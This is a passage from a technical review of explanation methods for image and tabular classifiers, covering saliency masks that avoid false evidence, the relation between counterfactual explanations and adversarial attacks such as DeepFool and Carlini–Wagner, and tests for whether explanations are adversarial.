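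The method enforces the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with a target list. For an area of 10%, the list is 90% zeros followed by 10% ones. This also excludes masks like the tabby-cat one, because a mask that dims every pixel by 1% keeps 99% of the image.

The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains only smooth masks. Each value in a coarse grid places a soft-edged disc on the full-size mask, and where discs overlap, the mask takes the highest value. Fong and colleagues prove that such a mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the edge of a disc. Ordinary blurring would also limit how fast the mask changes, but it would lower the peaks, so a small region could never reach the value 1.

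For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, a larger mask never scored lower than a smaller one, up to the area at which the score matched that of the full image. The sweep is slow because it takes 1,600 optimisation steps for each of six areas. The conclusion that no smaller region would be enough holds only among smooth masks, and only if the search found the best one. Smoothness is now a strict requirement, so a mask made of discs cannot follow the wires of a fence, even if the classifier uses only those wires.

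### Smoothness that can give way

MaRC, a method by Brinner and Zarrieß, makes smoothness negotiable. Every pixel or word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value at position $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big),$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the two positions. A large width spreads a weight over its neighbours. The objective rewards large widths but doesn't require them, so the mask can have a sharp border where that improves the classifier's scores enough. The search plays deletion and preservation at once, and for images it averages over several replacements and adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values.

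Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and so a newer design than the convolutional networks in the earlier studies. They ranked pixels by mask value and measured how much the class probability fell when only the top-ranked part remained, averaged over 19 sizes of that part. The drop was smaller for MaRC (0.196 on ResNet-101 and 0.139 on the transformer) than for Fong and Vedaldi's masks (0.260 and 0.174). When they removed the top-ranked part instead, the two methods were nearly level on ResNet-101 (0.612 and 0.605), and Integrated Gradients, which does not search, did better than both (0.641).

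In an experiment on film reviews, dropping the reward for large widths, which encourages smoothness, lowered the score for matching passages marked by human annotators from 0.163 to 0.091. But removing the top-ranked words then reduced the classifier's probability slightly more than before (by 0.535 rather than 0.518), and keeping only those words worked nearly as well as before. So smoothness here mainly made the explanations look more like human ones. Brinner and Zarrieß wanted that, but it improves plausibility more than faithfulness. A mask takes about a minute to compute for an image and two to three minutes for a text.

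### Filtering the gradient

All these restrictions on shape prevent false evidence by ruling out fine detail, including fine detail that the classifier really uses. The method of Wagner and colleagues, called FGVis, leaves the mask free to set every colour value of every pixel separately and restricts what happens inside the network instead. A neuron may be active in the explanation only as far as it was active in the original image. If $h(x)$ is a neuron's activation for the original and $h(e)$ its activation for the explanation, the rule is

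$$0 \le h(e) \le h(x) \quad \text{if } h(x) \ge 0,$$

with the signs reversed for negative activations. If a neuron indicates that some feature, such as an edge or a wheel, is present at some place, the explanation can then contain only features that the original had in the same place.

Wagner and colleagues enforce the rule through the gradient. Suppose a neuron had an activation of 2.0 in the original. As long as its activation in the explanation is between 0 and 2.0, the gradient passes backwards through it as usual. If the activation reaches 2.3, the filter sets the gradient through that neuron to zero, so it no longer drives the search to increase that activation. If a neuron was inactive in the original, the filter zeroes its gradient as soon as it becomes active. The filter doesn't change how the network computes its scores, so an activation can still exceed its limit.

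To test the filter, they asked for explanations of things that were not in the picture. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs that the network recognised with at least 99.5% confidence and, for each one, chose the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The search started from a plain grey image and restored parts of the photograph to make that class as probable as possible, with no penalty on the size of the mask. A sound method should fail at this, but without the filter the search succeeded every time. From a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, it made an image that the network classified as "limousine" with a probability of 1.

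In a second test they replaced the photograph with a black image and tried 998 classes in turn. Without the filter, the search again succeeded for all of them. With the filter, it almost never succeeded in either test:

| Network | Absent class in a photograph, no filter | Absent class in a photograph, with filter | Black image, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
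| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The 0.2% is two photographs. The network had low confidence in both results, and Wagner and colleagues assume that the photographs contained some real evidence for the class.

This is strong evidence that the filter stops a search from creating false evidence for a class. The evidence is weaker for deletion, which neither test covers and which produced the most fine-grained explanations in the study. The rule lets a deletion search weaken existing features, even when those features are a poor guide to what the classifier normally uses. The explanations for ResNet-50 also showed a grid pattern, partly outside the object, which Wagner and colleagues did not explain. They tested only convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015.

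The filter can reveal things that a smooth mask would hide. Explanations for "school bus" kept the yellow, while those for "minivan" kept mostly edges in no consistent colour. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of the photographs. After the swap, 8.3% of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. On photographs of the retina, the method detected small red dots, an early sign of diabetic eye disease, in 86% of the images that had them, compared with 50% for an earlier method based on coarse heat maps.

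The filter has no settings of its own, but the method still needs a weight for the size of the mask, and it tries up to 13 values with 500 steps each. The method also needs access to every layer of the network, which an outside auditor may not have. If a classifier recognises something partly by what is missing, the filter hides that evidence completely. Covering an object should then activate neurons that were inactive in the original image, and the filter ignores those neurons.

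### Penalising change inside the network

A softer constraint on the inner layers is a penalty on perceptual distance, which is the difference between a network's internal responses to two images. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that a tiny change to an image can grow from layer to layer until it overturns the prediction. They use no mask. Their search changes the image $x$ into $x'$ by minimising

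$$(M(x') - T)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2.$$

$M$ is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, $T$ is a negative target for $M$ that forces the label to change, and $C^{(l)}$ is the response of layer $l$. The middle term penalizes flipping the label through changes that grow as they pass through the network. The resulting change is still invisible, but it tends to be concentrated on the object, so Elliott and colleagues blur its size at each pixel to make a heat map.

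Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the main area of each heat map and counted how often it missed the labelled object. With the best cut-off for each variant, the error on 2,000 ImageNet images was 46% without the perceptual penalty and 43% with it. A further version, which multiplies the change by the image gradient, reached 41%, still a modest gain. They chose the layers by trying many combinations on the first 1,000 validation images, which are among the 2,000 used to report the error. Different tasks worked best with different layers, so the main drawback is the tuning required. The viewer also gets a blurred heat map instead of a change they can see.

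### Masking edges instead of pixels

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) equates false evidence in masks with invented edges. Its method, ShearletX, represents an image as a sum of small elongated ripples, called shearlets, each with its own position, size and direction. The mask weakens or removes individual ripples, so it can separate a fine pattern from another pattern in the same place, which no smooth mask over pixels can do. In one example, it keeps a harp and removes the child playing it.

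Kolek and colleagues prove that masking shearlets cannot create an edge. As shearlets get finer, their strengths fall off slowly at an edge and very fast in a smooth area. The mask multiplies each strength by a number between 0 and 1, so the decline in a smooth area stays fast and the area stays smooth. The proof applies to idealised images with unlimited detail, which digital images only approximate. It also covers only the finished explanation. During the search, the classifier receives random noise in place of the removed shearlets, and the method averages over 16 noise samples so that no single sample can decide the result.

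To see how well the theorem holds in practice, they defined a hallucination score:

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the original}}{\text{edge pixels in the original}}.$$

They compared four kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet-18. Unrestricted pixel masks had extremely high scores, and in one case the search had drawn a barn that was not in the image. The fixed-area smooth masks of Fong and colleagues scored very close to zero. ShearletX and a variant that uses wavelets, a simpler kind of ripple, scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average. Their worst cases were still far better than those of the unrestricted masks.

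A second score divides the share of the class probability that an explanation retains by the share of the image's information that it retains. ShearletX beat the smooth masks on all three versions of this score. On the version that measures information by entropy, however, the unrestricted masks came first, because false evidence keeps the class probability high with very little information. A method can therefore score well on such a measure because of its artifacts.

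The hallucination score counts only edges, so a false tint or a soft change in brightness would not affect it. The edge detector is also built on shearlets, so it may rely on some of the same assumptions as the method about what an edge is. ShearletX is slow, taking 54 seconds per image compared with 12 for the smooth masks, and it can distort colours that are irrelevant to the classification. A viewer must interpret a sparse drawing of edges and textures instead of a region of a photograph.

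### Filling the gap with something plausible

Chang and colleagues ask what the classifier would predict if it had not seen a region, averaged over everything that might plausibly have been there, rather than restricting the mask. Their method, FIDO, fills the region using a generative model, a network trained to complete pictures with missing parts. The model continues the surrounding texture, whereas grey or blur would leave an obvious hole. FIDO also replaces the usual mask, which allows in-between values, with a probability for each pixel. At every step it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, and adjusts the probabilities according to the classifier's scores. Each mask either keeps a pixel or replaces it entirely, so faint dimming is impossible.

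*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, which introduced FIDO, used a measure from Dabkowski and Gal that involves no mask to compare ways of filling gaps. The measure crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the selected region, enlarges the crop, and combines its size with the classifier's confidence. Lower scores are better. On 50,000 ImageNet images, FIDO scored 0.836 when it filled gaps with the average colour, 0.766 with blur and −0.021 with its best generative model. Boxes that people had drawn around the objects scored 0.392. The same generative model helped Fong and Vedaldi's search much less. On 1,000 images, that combination scored 0.535 at best, compared with −0.092 for FIDO, so realistic filling is not enough by itself.

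Chang and colleagues also estimated the amount of false evidence as the share of selected pixels outside the box around the object. On 1,971 images, this share was lowest with the same generative model. But the measure counts real context as an error. In one of their examples, FIDO selects the net around a fish, and they think the classifier does use the net. Some small artifacts remained even with realistic filling, so FIDO uses a coarse grid of 56 by 56 values and a weak total-variation penalty. FIDO takes about a minute per image.

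Generative filling also limits what a mask can reveal. Kolek and colleagues decided against it because a good generative model may restore what the mask deleted. If the search removes half of a zebra and the generative model fills the stripes back in, the prediction stays the same and the deleted half looks unimportant. In a sense that correctly answers Chang and colleagues' question, because the rest of the picture did imply the stripes, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the classifier used them. A poor generative model may instead add new evidence.

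Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a new classifier on masked images so that it becomes familiar with them. But Qin and colleagues show that when a program that selects pixels is trained together with a classifier that receives only the selected pixels, the position of those pixels can become a code for the label. In their example, a single pixel from an irrelevant part of the image was enough for 72% accuracy. Their own method keeps the original classifier and trains two generative models, one to rebuild the image from the selected pixels and one to rebuild it from the rest. The classifier then labels both reconstructions. However, the generative models are trained partly to make the classifier give the original label, so they could add false evidence to the reconstructions. The main safeguard is a penalty for departing from the original image.

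## Is a counterfactual explanation different from an adversarial example?

Unlike a mask search, which can only keep or replace the contents of a picture, a counterfactual search can change an input in any way that suits its objective, and so can an adversarial attack. When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they described the output of DeepFool, a well-known attack, as "a counterfactual by a different name".

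### An explanation method and two attacks

Take a classifier that approves a loan if its score $f(x)$ is above zero and refuses it if the score is below zero. Dividing Wachter and colleagues' objective by its weight on the score gives an equivalent form, with a target score $s$ and a weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the applicant's data $x$:

$$(f(x')-s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x,x').$$

Raising the weight on the score, as their search does, here means lowering $\lambda$ towards zero.

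DeepFool has no target score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the smallest change $r$ that flips the label:

$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign} f(x+r)\neq \operatorname{sign} f(x).$$

For a deep network, their algorithm replaces the score with its tangent at the current point, takes the shortest step to where the tangent reaches zero, and repeats this until the label changes. The steps can end on the boundary between the classes, so the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it.

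Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, allow any number of classes. If $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $t$ is the class the attacker wants, their attack minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\max\!\big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x')\big),$$

with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The second term drops to zero once $t$ has the highest score. From then on, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the search only has to reduce the distance. The attacker tries several values of $c$. In a test that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but less efficiently.

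### Solving the linear case

If the score is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, all three problems have exact solutions. Let $m = s - f(x)$ be the gap between the current score and the target, let $\delta = x'-x$ be the change, and measure distance by the sum of squared changes. Wachter and colleagues' objective is then

$$(w\cdot\delta - m)^2 + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2.$$

At the minimum its gradient is zero, so $(w\cdot\delta - m)\,w + \lambda\delta = 0$. This makes $\delta$ a multiple of $w$. Substituting $\delta = a\,w$ gives $a(\lambda + \lVert w\rVert_2^2) = m$, and therefore

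$$\delta_{\text{counterfactual}} = \frac{m}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w, \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w.$$

DeepFool's step is the perpendicular from $x$ to the boundary. If the target score is zero, $m$ equals $-f(x)$, and the two steps point in the same direction for every $\lambda$. The counterfactual step is slightly shorter, and the difference in length vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

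For example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = -3$, so that $\lVert w\rVert_2^2 = 25$. DeepFool's step is $3/25$ times $w$, which is (0.36, 0.48) and has length 0.6, and it brings the score to exactly zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the counterfactual step is $3/26$ times $w$, about (0.346, 0.462), which leaves the score at −0.115, just short of the boundary. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the score reaches −0.012. In practice, someone who wants an approved application would set the target slightly above zero, as DeepFool does by adding 2% to its step.

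With two classes whose scores are $f$ and $-f$, Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same answer, exactly (0.36, 0.48), for any $c$ above $m/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, which is 0.12 in the example. For smaller $c$, its solution is $c\,w$.

Changing the distance function makes a bigger difference than changing the method. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the shortest way to the boundary is to raise only the second feature, by 0.75. If distance is the largest single change, the shortest way is to raise both features by 0.43. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show how to adapt DeepFool to such distances, so an attacker can use them too.

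Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes, with each change divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easy to put into a sentence. A poor choice of distance can produce impossible values. In their law-school data, one student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When they held race at a valid value and used unscaled squared distance, the search for inputs that give an average prediction returned a grade average of −1.6, because grades span a much narrower range than exam scores. After they rescaled the features by their standard deviations, the search returned a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

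### Comparing the methods on real data

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out limits on how far the results of such methods can differ. For a linear score, they prove that the distance between the counterfactual and DeepFool's result is at most

$$\left\lVert \frac{m}{\lambda}\Big(I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\Big)+\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,I\right\rVert_p \lVert w\rVert_p .$$

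The limit for Carlini and Wagner's attack has the same form, with $-c$ in place of $f(x)/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. For neural networks, both limits apply to a linear approximation of the network around the input.

These limits are very loose. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the formula allows a distance of 14.4 (for $p = 2$), while the two results are only 0.023 apart. The matrix in the formula is large in directions perpendicular to $w$, although neither method moves in those directions. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the limit grows without bound while the true distance goes to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations of their limits on real data, but that is weak evidence of similarity. For a target score of zero, the two solutions above give the exact distance:

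$$\frac{\lambda\,|f(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2\,(\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2)}.$$

This supports their observation that the methods agree most closely for inputs near the boundary. They also give a positive $\lambda$ at which they say the two results coincide exactly, but their derivation omits a factor of $1/\lambda$. In the example, that value of $\lambda$ would leave the score at −0.12.

Their third comparison is between C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and natural adversarial examples (NAE), an attack. Both use a generative model to compress each record into a short code, then look for the smallest change to the code that flips the label of the decoded record. The two objectives are identical if the methods use the same generative model and may change every feature.

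The experiments are more informative than the limits. Pawelczyk and colleagues used three standard datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting release on bail) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, then used the explanation methods and the attacks to turn unfavourable predictions for the same people into favourable ones. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the averages for the settings with complete results.

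| Data and classifier | Explanation method | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, network | Wachter and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS, network | C-CHVAE | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Adult, logistic regression | Wachter and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Adult, logistic regression | C-CHVAE | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adult, network | Wachter and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
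| Adult, network | C-CHVAE | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

On German Credit, C-CHVAE and NAE correlated at 0.99 for both classifiers. In every row, the explanation method's results are closest to those of attacks that search in the same way. Whether a method works on the features directly or through a generative model is therefore a much better guide to its output than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

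However, Pawelczyk and colleagues used Euclidean distance for every method, not the distance Wachter and colleagues recommend. They also let the explanation methods change every feature, including those an applicant cannot change, such as age. Both choices make the comparison fair, but they remove the main practical differences between an explanation and an attack.

### Does the meaning of the features make the difference?

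Wachter and colleagues thought their counterfactuals differed from adversarial examples in two ways. Standard attacks make tiny changes to many variables, whereas a good explanation changes only a few. Altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a "possible world", meaning a way things could have been.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. They counter the first with an attack by Su and colleagues that changes a single pixel. This change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, but it explains nothing. They counter the second by pointing out that adversarial images can exist in the world, since they can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent because both search for the closest input with a different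 label.

Browne and Swift base the distinction on the meaning of the features that change. "Income" and "grade average" are concepts that an applicant understands and can argue about. Even a counterfactual that changes someone's race is informative, because it gives grounds for throwing out the decision. The redness of one pixel means nothing to people, and the features they care about in a photograph are spread over many pixels. Browne and Swift therefore suggest looking for meaning inside the network. In an invented example, they explain the label "building" by saying that a neuron that generally responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". They concede that neurons with such clear meanings seemed to be the exception.

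### Does the true label make the difference?

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ by definition, even if one procedure can produce both. For example, an image classifier that is right about every input that has a correct label would have no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it. A search could still find a counterfactual, such as a 9 that looks similar to the original 3.

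Freiesleben defines a counterfactual to $x$ as an input $x'$ that gets a different prediction and minimizes the distance $d(x', x)$. An adversarial example also gets a different prediction, but it only has to lie within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The classifier's prediction must be wrong for an adversarial example but may be right or wrong for a counterfactual.

The less important of the two differences is how close the result must be to the original input. An attacker can accept a larger change than necessary, and may even prefer one, since adversarial examples farther from the decision boundary transfer better to other models. In an explanation, an unnecessary change is misleading. Suppose a higher salary would be enough to get a loan, but the search returns an applicant with a higher salary and a different gender. The real applicant would conclude that gender had influenced the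 decision when it had not.

Freiesleben also explains why the same formula tends to produce explanations when applied to tabular data and adversarial examples when applied to photographs. Training images of different classes lie far apart, so a nearby input with a different label is probably in a region where the classifier had no training data and is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer variables with simpler relationships, and counterfactual methods for it often add constraints that keep the result realistic.

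Freiesleben objects to Browne and Swift that attacks on tabular data also exist. Ballet and colleagues build them by changing features that experts consider irrelevant. Other researchers, without interpreting any neurons, have produced image counterfactuals that seem meaningful. These are good counterexamples to a rule that distinguishes counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by the type of data. The example of a perfect classifier is less damaging, because Browne and Swift claim only that the procedures are equivalent, and the same procedure can produce different kinds of output on a perfect classifier and a flawed one.

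### Three cases

An applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. Browne and Swift would call this an explanation, because income means something to the applicant. Freiesleben's test requires knowing whether an otherwise identical person with the higher income deserves the loan. That person does not exist, and Browne and Swift argue that such decisions have no independent true answer anyway.

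Freiesleben's own variation on the loan case is harder. A bank's model has learned that people with more pets repay more often, and an applicant gets the loan by claiming two extra pets. If pets have no bearing on repayment, the model is wrong about the altered application, which makes it an adversarial example. It may also be the closest application that gets approved, which would make it a counterfactual. "Two more pets" is a meaningful change, and the bank would learn something important about its model from it, so the adversarial example is itself the explanation.

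Suppose a search turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 by closing its two gaps. Anyone can describe this change, even though no single pixel has a meaning. Browne and Swift's account handles this case only if meaning can belong to the whole change rather than to each input variable. On Freiesleben's account, the new picture is not adversarial, because it is an 8 and the classifier labels it "8".

The readable 8 may not be a counterfactual either, because Freiesleben defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different label. A few faint grey pixels might flip the label long before the gaps in the digit close. The image with those pixels would then be the counterfactual, and the readable 8 only a more distant alternative, although the 8 is the better explanation. Freiesleben doubts that a distance function closer to human perception would solve this, because adversarial images look almost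 identical to the originals and any sensible distance would rate them as close. Some methods instead use generative models to restrict which images the search can reach.

The third case is a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels correctly until an invisible change switches the label to "dog". Under both accounts the altered photograph is adversarial, under one because the change means nothing to a viewer and under the other because the new label is wrong. But suppose the classifier had labeled the original cat a dog, and an equally invisible change corrected the label to "cat". Freiesleben would not call this altered photograph adversarial, because its new label is right. Yet a viewer learns no more from this change than from the first. When judging explanations, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a visible change accounts for the new prediction than whether the new prediction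 is correct.

### What one can check without the true label

One query to the classifier shows whether the prediction changed, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the change to the input and the number of features involved. It is harder to check that a counterfactual is the closest one. Finding a closer one disproves the claim, but a search on a deep network usually can't prove it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may miss the smallest change. Unnecessary changes are easier to test for. In the example with salary and gender, one can restore the original gender and see whether the approval stands.

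People can also judge whether a change is visible without knowing the correct label. Someone with no medical training can confirm that two scans look identical. If the scans also show the same patient in the same condition, they have the same true label. A classifier that gives them different labels must be wrong about at least one, although the comparison alone is not enough to tell which.

Freiesleben's test of misclassification normally needs the true label, which may be hard or impossible to obtain. He suggests using causal knowledge instead, so that a change counts as adversarial if it flips the prediction through features that do not causally affect the outcome. If experts agree that owning pets does not make people repay their loans, the bank can reject an approval that depended on pet ownership without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. This requires at least part of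 a causal model, which is difficult to establish even for tabular data, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

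## How can one test whether an explanation is adversarial?

Studies of counterfactual methods commonly report a flip rate, which is the fraction of attempts that change the classifier's decision. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure validity, although the paper notes that a search guided only by the classifier's gradient often ends in an adversarial example. The flip rate can't reveal this because adversarial attacks also change the decision, and with suitable settings Carlini and Wagner's attack would score 100%.

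Farid and colleagues also measure how far the pixels move from the original image, and how closely the counterfactuals as a group resemble real photographs. An invisible change scores well on both measures because it barely alters a real photograph.

### Trying the counterfactual on a second classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, add a check with a surrogate classifier. This is a second network that they train to imitate the first, starting from different random weights. Their non-adversarial rate is

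$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{counterfactuals that flip both classifiers}}{\text{counterfactuals that flip the original classifier}}.$$

The original network and the surrogate have to agree on realistic images, but they can disagree on other inputs. Suppose the original classifier's score is $x_1 + 0.8\,x_2$, where $x_2$ was zero in all the training data and 0.8 is the weight's random starting value. A surrogate might have the score $x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$, which is the same on all the training data. The input (−1, 0) has a score of −1 under both. Raising $x_2$ to 2 flips the original's prediction, because its score becomes 0.6, while the surrogate's score drops to −1.6. Raising $x_1$ to 1 instead flips both predictions. In a photograph, a pattern fitted to one network's random weights acts almost like random noise on another network, so most of its effects should cancel.

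In one experiment, the classifier judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. The training photographs had a copyright tag in the corner that was correlated with smiling, so the classifier could rely on the tag instead of the face. DiME, a method that edits pictures with an image generator, flipped the classifier's decision in 88.5% of attempts. Only 12.4% of those edits also flipped the surrogate's decision, so about 11% of all attempts produced a counterfactual that passed the test.

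A high non-adversarial rate can mislead too if the flip rate is low. ACE, another method, scored 100% on a set of synthetic pictures, but it had flipped only 3.4% of them. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, therefore also report a non-adversarial flip rate, which counts both kinds of failure:

$$\text{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(\tilde x_i)=t_i\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(\tilde x_i)=t_i\big).$$

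$N$ is the number of original images, $\tilde x_i$ is the counterfactual for image $i$, $t_i$ is the class it should receive, and $f$ and $f_{\text{sur}}$ are the classifier and its surrogate. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With one attempt per image, the formula gives the flip rate times the non-adversarial rate, or 11% in the smiling example. With several attempts, it uses the attempt that gives the original classifier the most confidence in the target class. That attempt may be adversarial, even if another attempt for the same image made a visible change and both classifiers assigned the result to the target class.

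A counterfactual can fail the check without being adversarial. Bender and colleagues describe classifiers that rely about equally on two cues, such as hair colour and sex. If an edit changes only the hair, the cues conflict, and whether the decision flips is close to random. The original classifier and the surrogate may therefore disagree about an edit that anyone can see.

### Patterns that pass

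The more serious weakness is that some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Bender and colleagues concede that such a pattern would pass both of their surrogate tests, and they call good scores necessary but not sufficient. Their earlier method, SCE, is a likely example in their own results. On hair colour, it had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, although it often flipped the decision by painting masks and textures onto faces.

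The surrogate check probably catches more of the faintest adversarial patterns than of the somewhat stronger ones, because Crawford and colleagues found that quirks of a single network are most common among the smallest adversarial changes. The check also favours methods that themselves use an imitation of the classifier. SCE, for example, follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation, so its counterfactuals have already worked on one imitation before they are tested on another.

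Training the surrogate on different data would make the check stricter, but some adversarial examples would still transfer to the surrogate.

### Repairing a classifier with its own counterfactuals

Bender and colleagues added a test in 2025 that measures whether counterfactuals are useful. It starts with a classifier that relies on a known false cue, such as the copyright tag. The method under test produces counterfactuals, and a teacher compares each one with its original. If the person has really stopped smiling, the teacher discards the picture. If the person is still smiling and only the tag has changed, the picture goes into the training data with its original label, "smiling". After further training on these pictures, the classifier should rely less on the tag. The researchers then measure its accuracy on data in which the false cue no longer predicts the label, and compute

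$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}},$$

the share of the original errors that the procedure removed. An increase from 60% to 80% gives a gain of 50%. DiME's gain in the smiling experiment was 3.0%, which fits its low non-adversarial rate.

Adversarial counterfactuals should score badly on gain because they teach the classifier little about the false cue. If an invisible pattern flips the decision, the smile is unchanged, so the teacher keeps the original label. The classifier may learn to ignore the pattern, but it can still use the tag. Bender and colleagues therefore believe gain does not share the blind spot of the surrogate tests, and they give it the most weight.

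But a high gain doesn't mean that most of the counterfactuals are sound. One task in the 2026 experiments was to judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the false cue. On this task, DiME had a gain of 69.1%, although its non-adversarial flip rate was only 8.0%. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable examples can repair a classifier on a simple dataset. In the 2025 experiments, DiME had a gain of 9.3% on the same kind of task. The setups differed, so this isn't a failed replication, but the gain in one study is a poor guide to the gain in another.

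The result also depends on the teacher, which is usually a program. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) compared four teachers on the square task. The best was an "oracle", a classifier trained on data without the false cue. A human teacher and a program that knew which pixels contained the square also improved the classifier. A teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, so the extra pictures alone did not cause the improvement. In the 2026 study, the oracle judged every picture, and in a separate test a person instead gave one verdict for each group of similar edits. With the person, the gain hardly changed on the squares (80.1%, compared with 79.2% for the oracle), but on hair colour it fell from 32.7% to 20.9%.

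Gain is also a coarse measure when the classifier makes few errors. One classifier in the 2026 study distinguished freight cars from passenger cars and relied partly on visible rail tracks. The repair raised its average accuracy over four groups of photographs from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 21.6%. The group of passenger cars with tracks had only 17 photographs, so classifying one more of them correctly would raise the average by about 1.5 percentage points, nearly twice the improvement from the repair.

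### Deletion and insertion curves

A mask or an attribution map ranks pixels by importance, and the usual test removes the most important first. The deletion curve shows the class probability as they are removed, and its score is the average probability over all the steps, so lower is better. If the probability goes 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0, the score is 0.28. A worse ranking might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0, for a score of 0.50. The insertion curve starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher average is better.

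Both curves depend on how the classifier reacts to images with missing regions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 increasingly labelled the results "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which fit the grid of black squares. With a quarter of the image removed, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the original object. Its prediction often changed even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

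This can make the test useless for comparing explanations. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches and recorded how soon the ResNet's prediction changed. They used LIME rankings for the ResNet itself, for a second copy of the network, and for a network of a different design, as well as random rankings. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four.

The network of a different design was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a set. Researchers can leave a patch out of the set instead of replacing it with a black square. On this network, the explanations made for it did best, and the random ones changed few predictions. This remedy works, but only for classifiers that accept incomplete sets of patches, and it can't test a mask with details finer than a patch.

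An explanation search can exploit the unfamiliar pictures. Wagner and colleagues' method, FGVis, achieved a deletion score of 0.064 on a ResNet-50, while the best of four other methods scored 0.108 (lower is better). Wagner and colleagues credit the fine detail of their masks. But FGVis finds its masks by searching for the smallest deletion that destroys the prediction, which is almost what the deletion score measures, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from better explanations.

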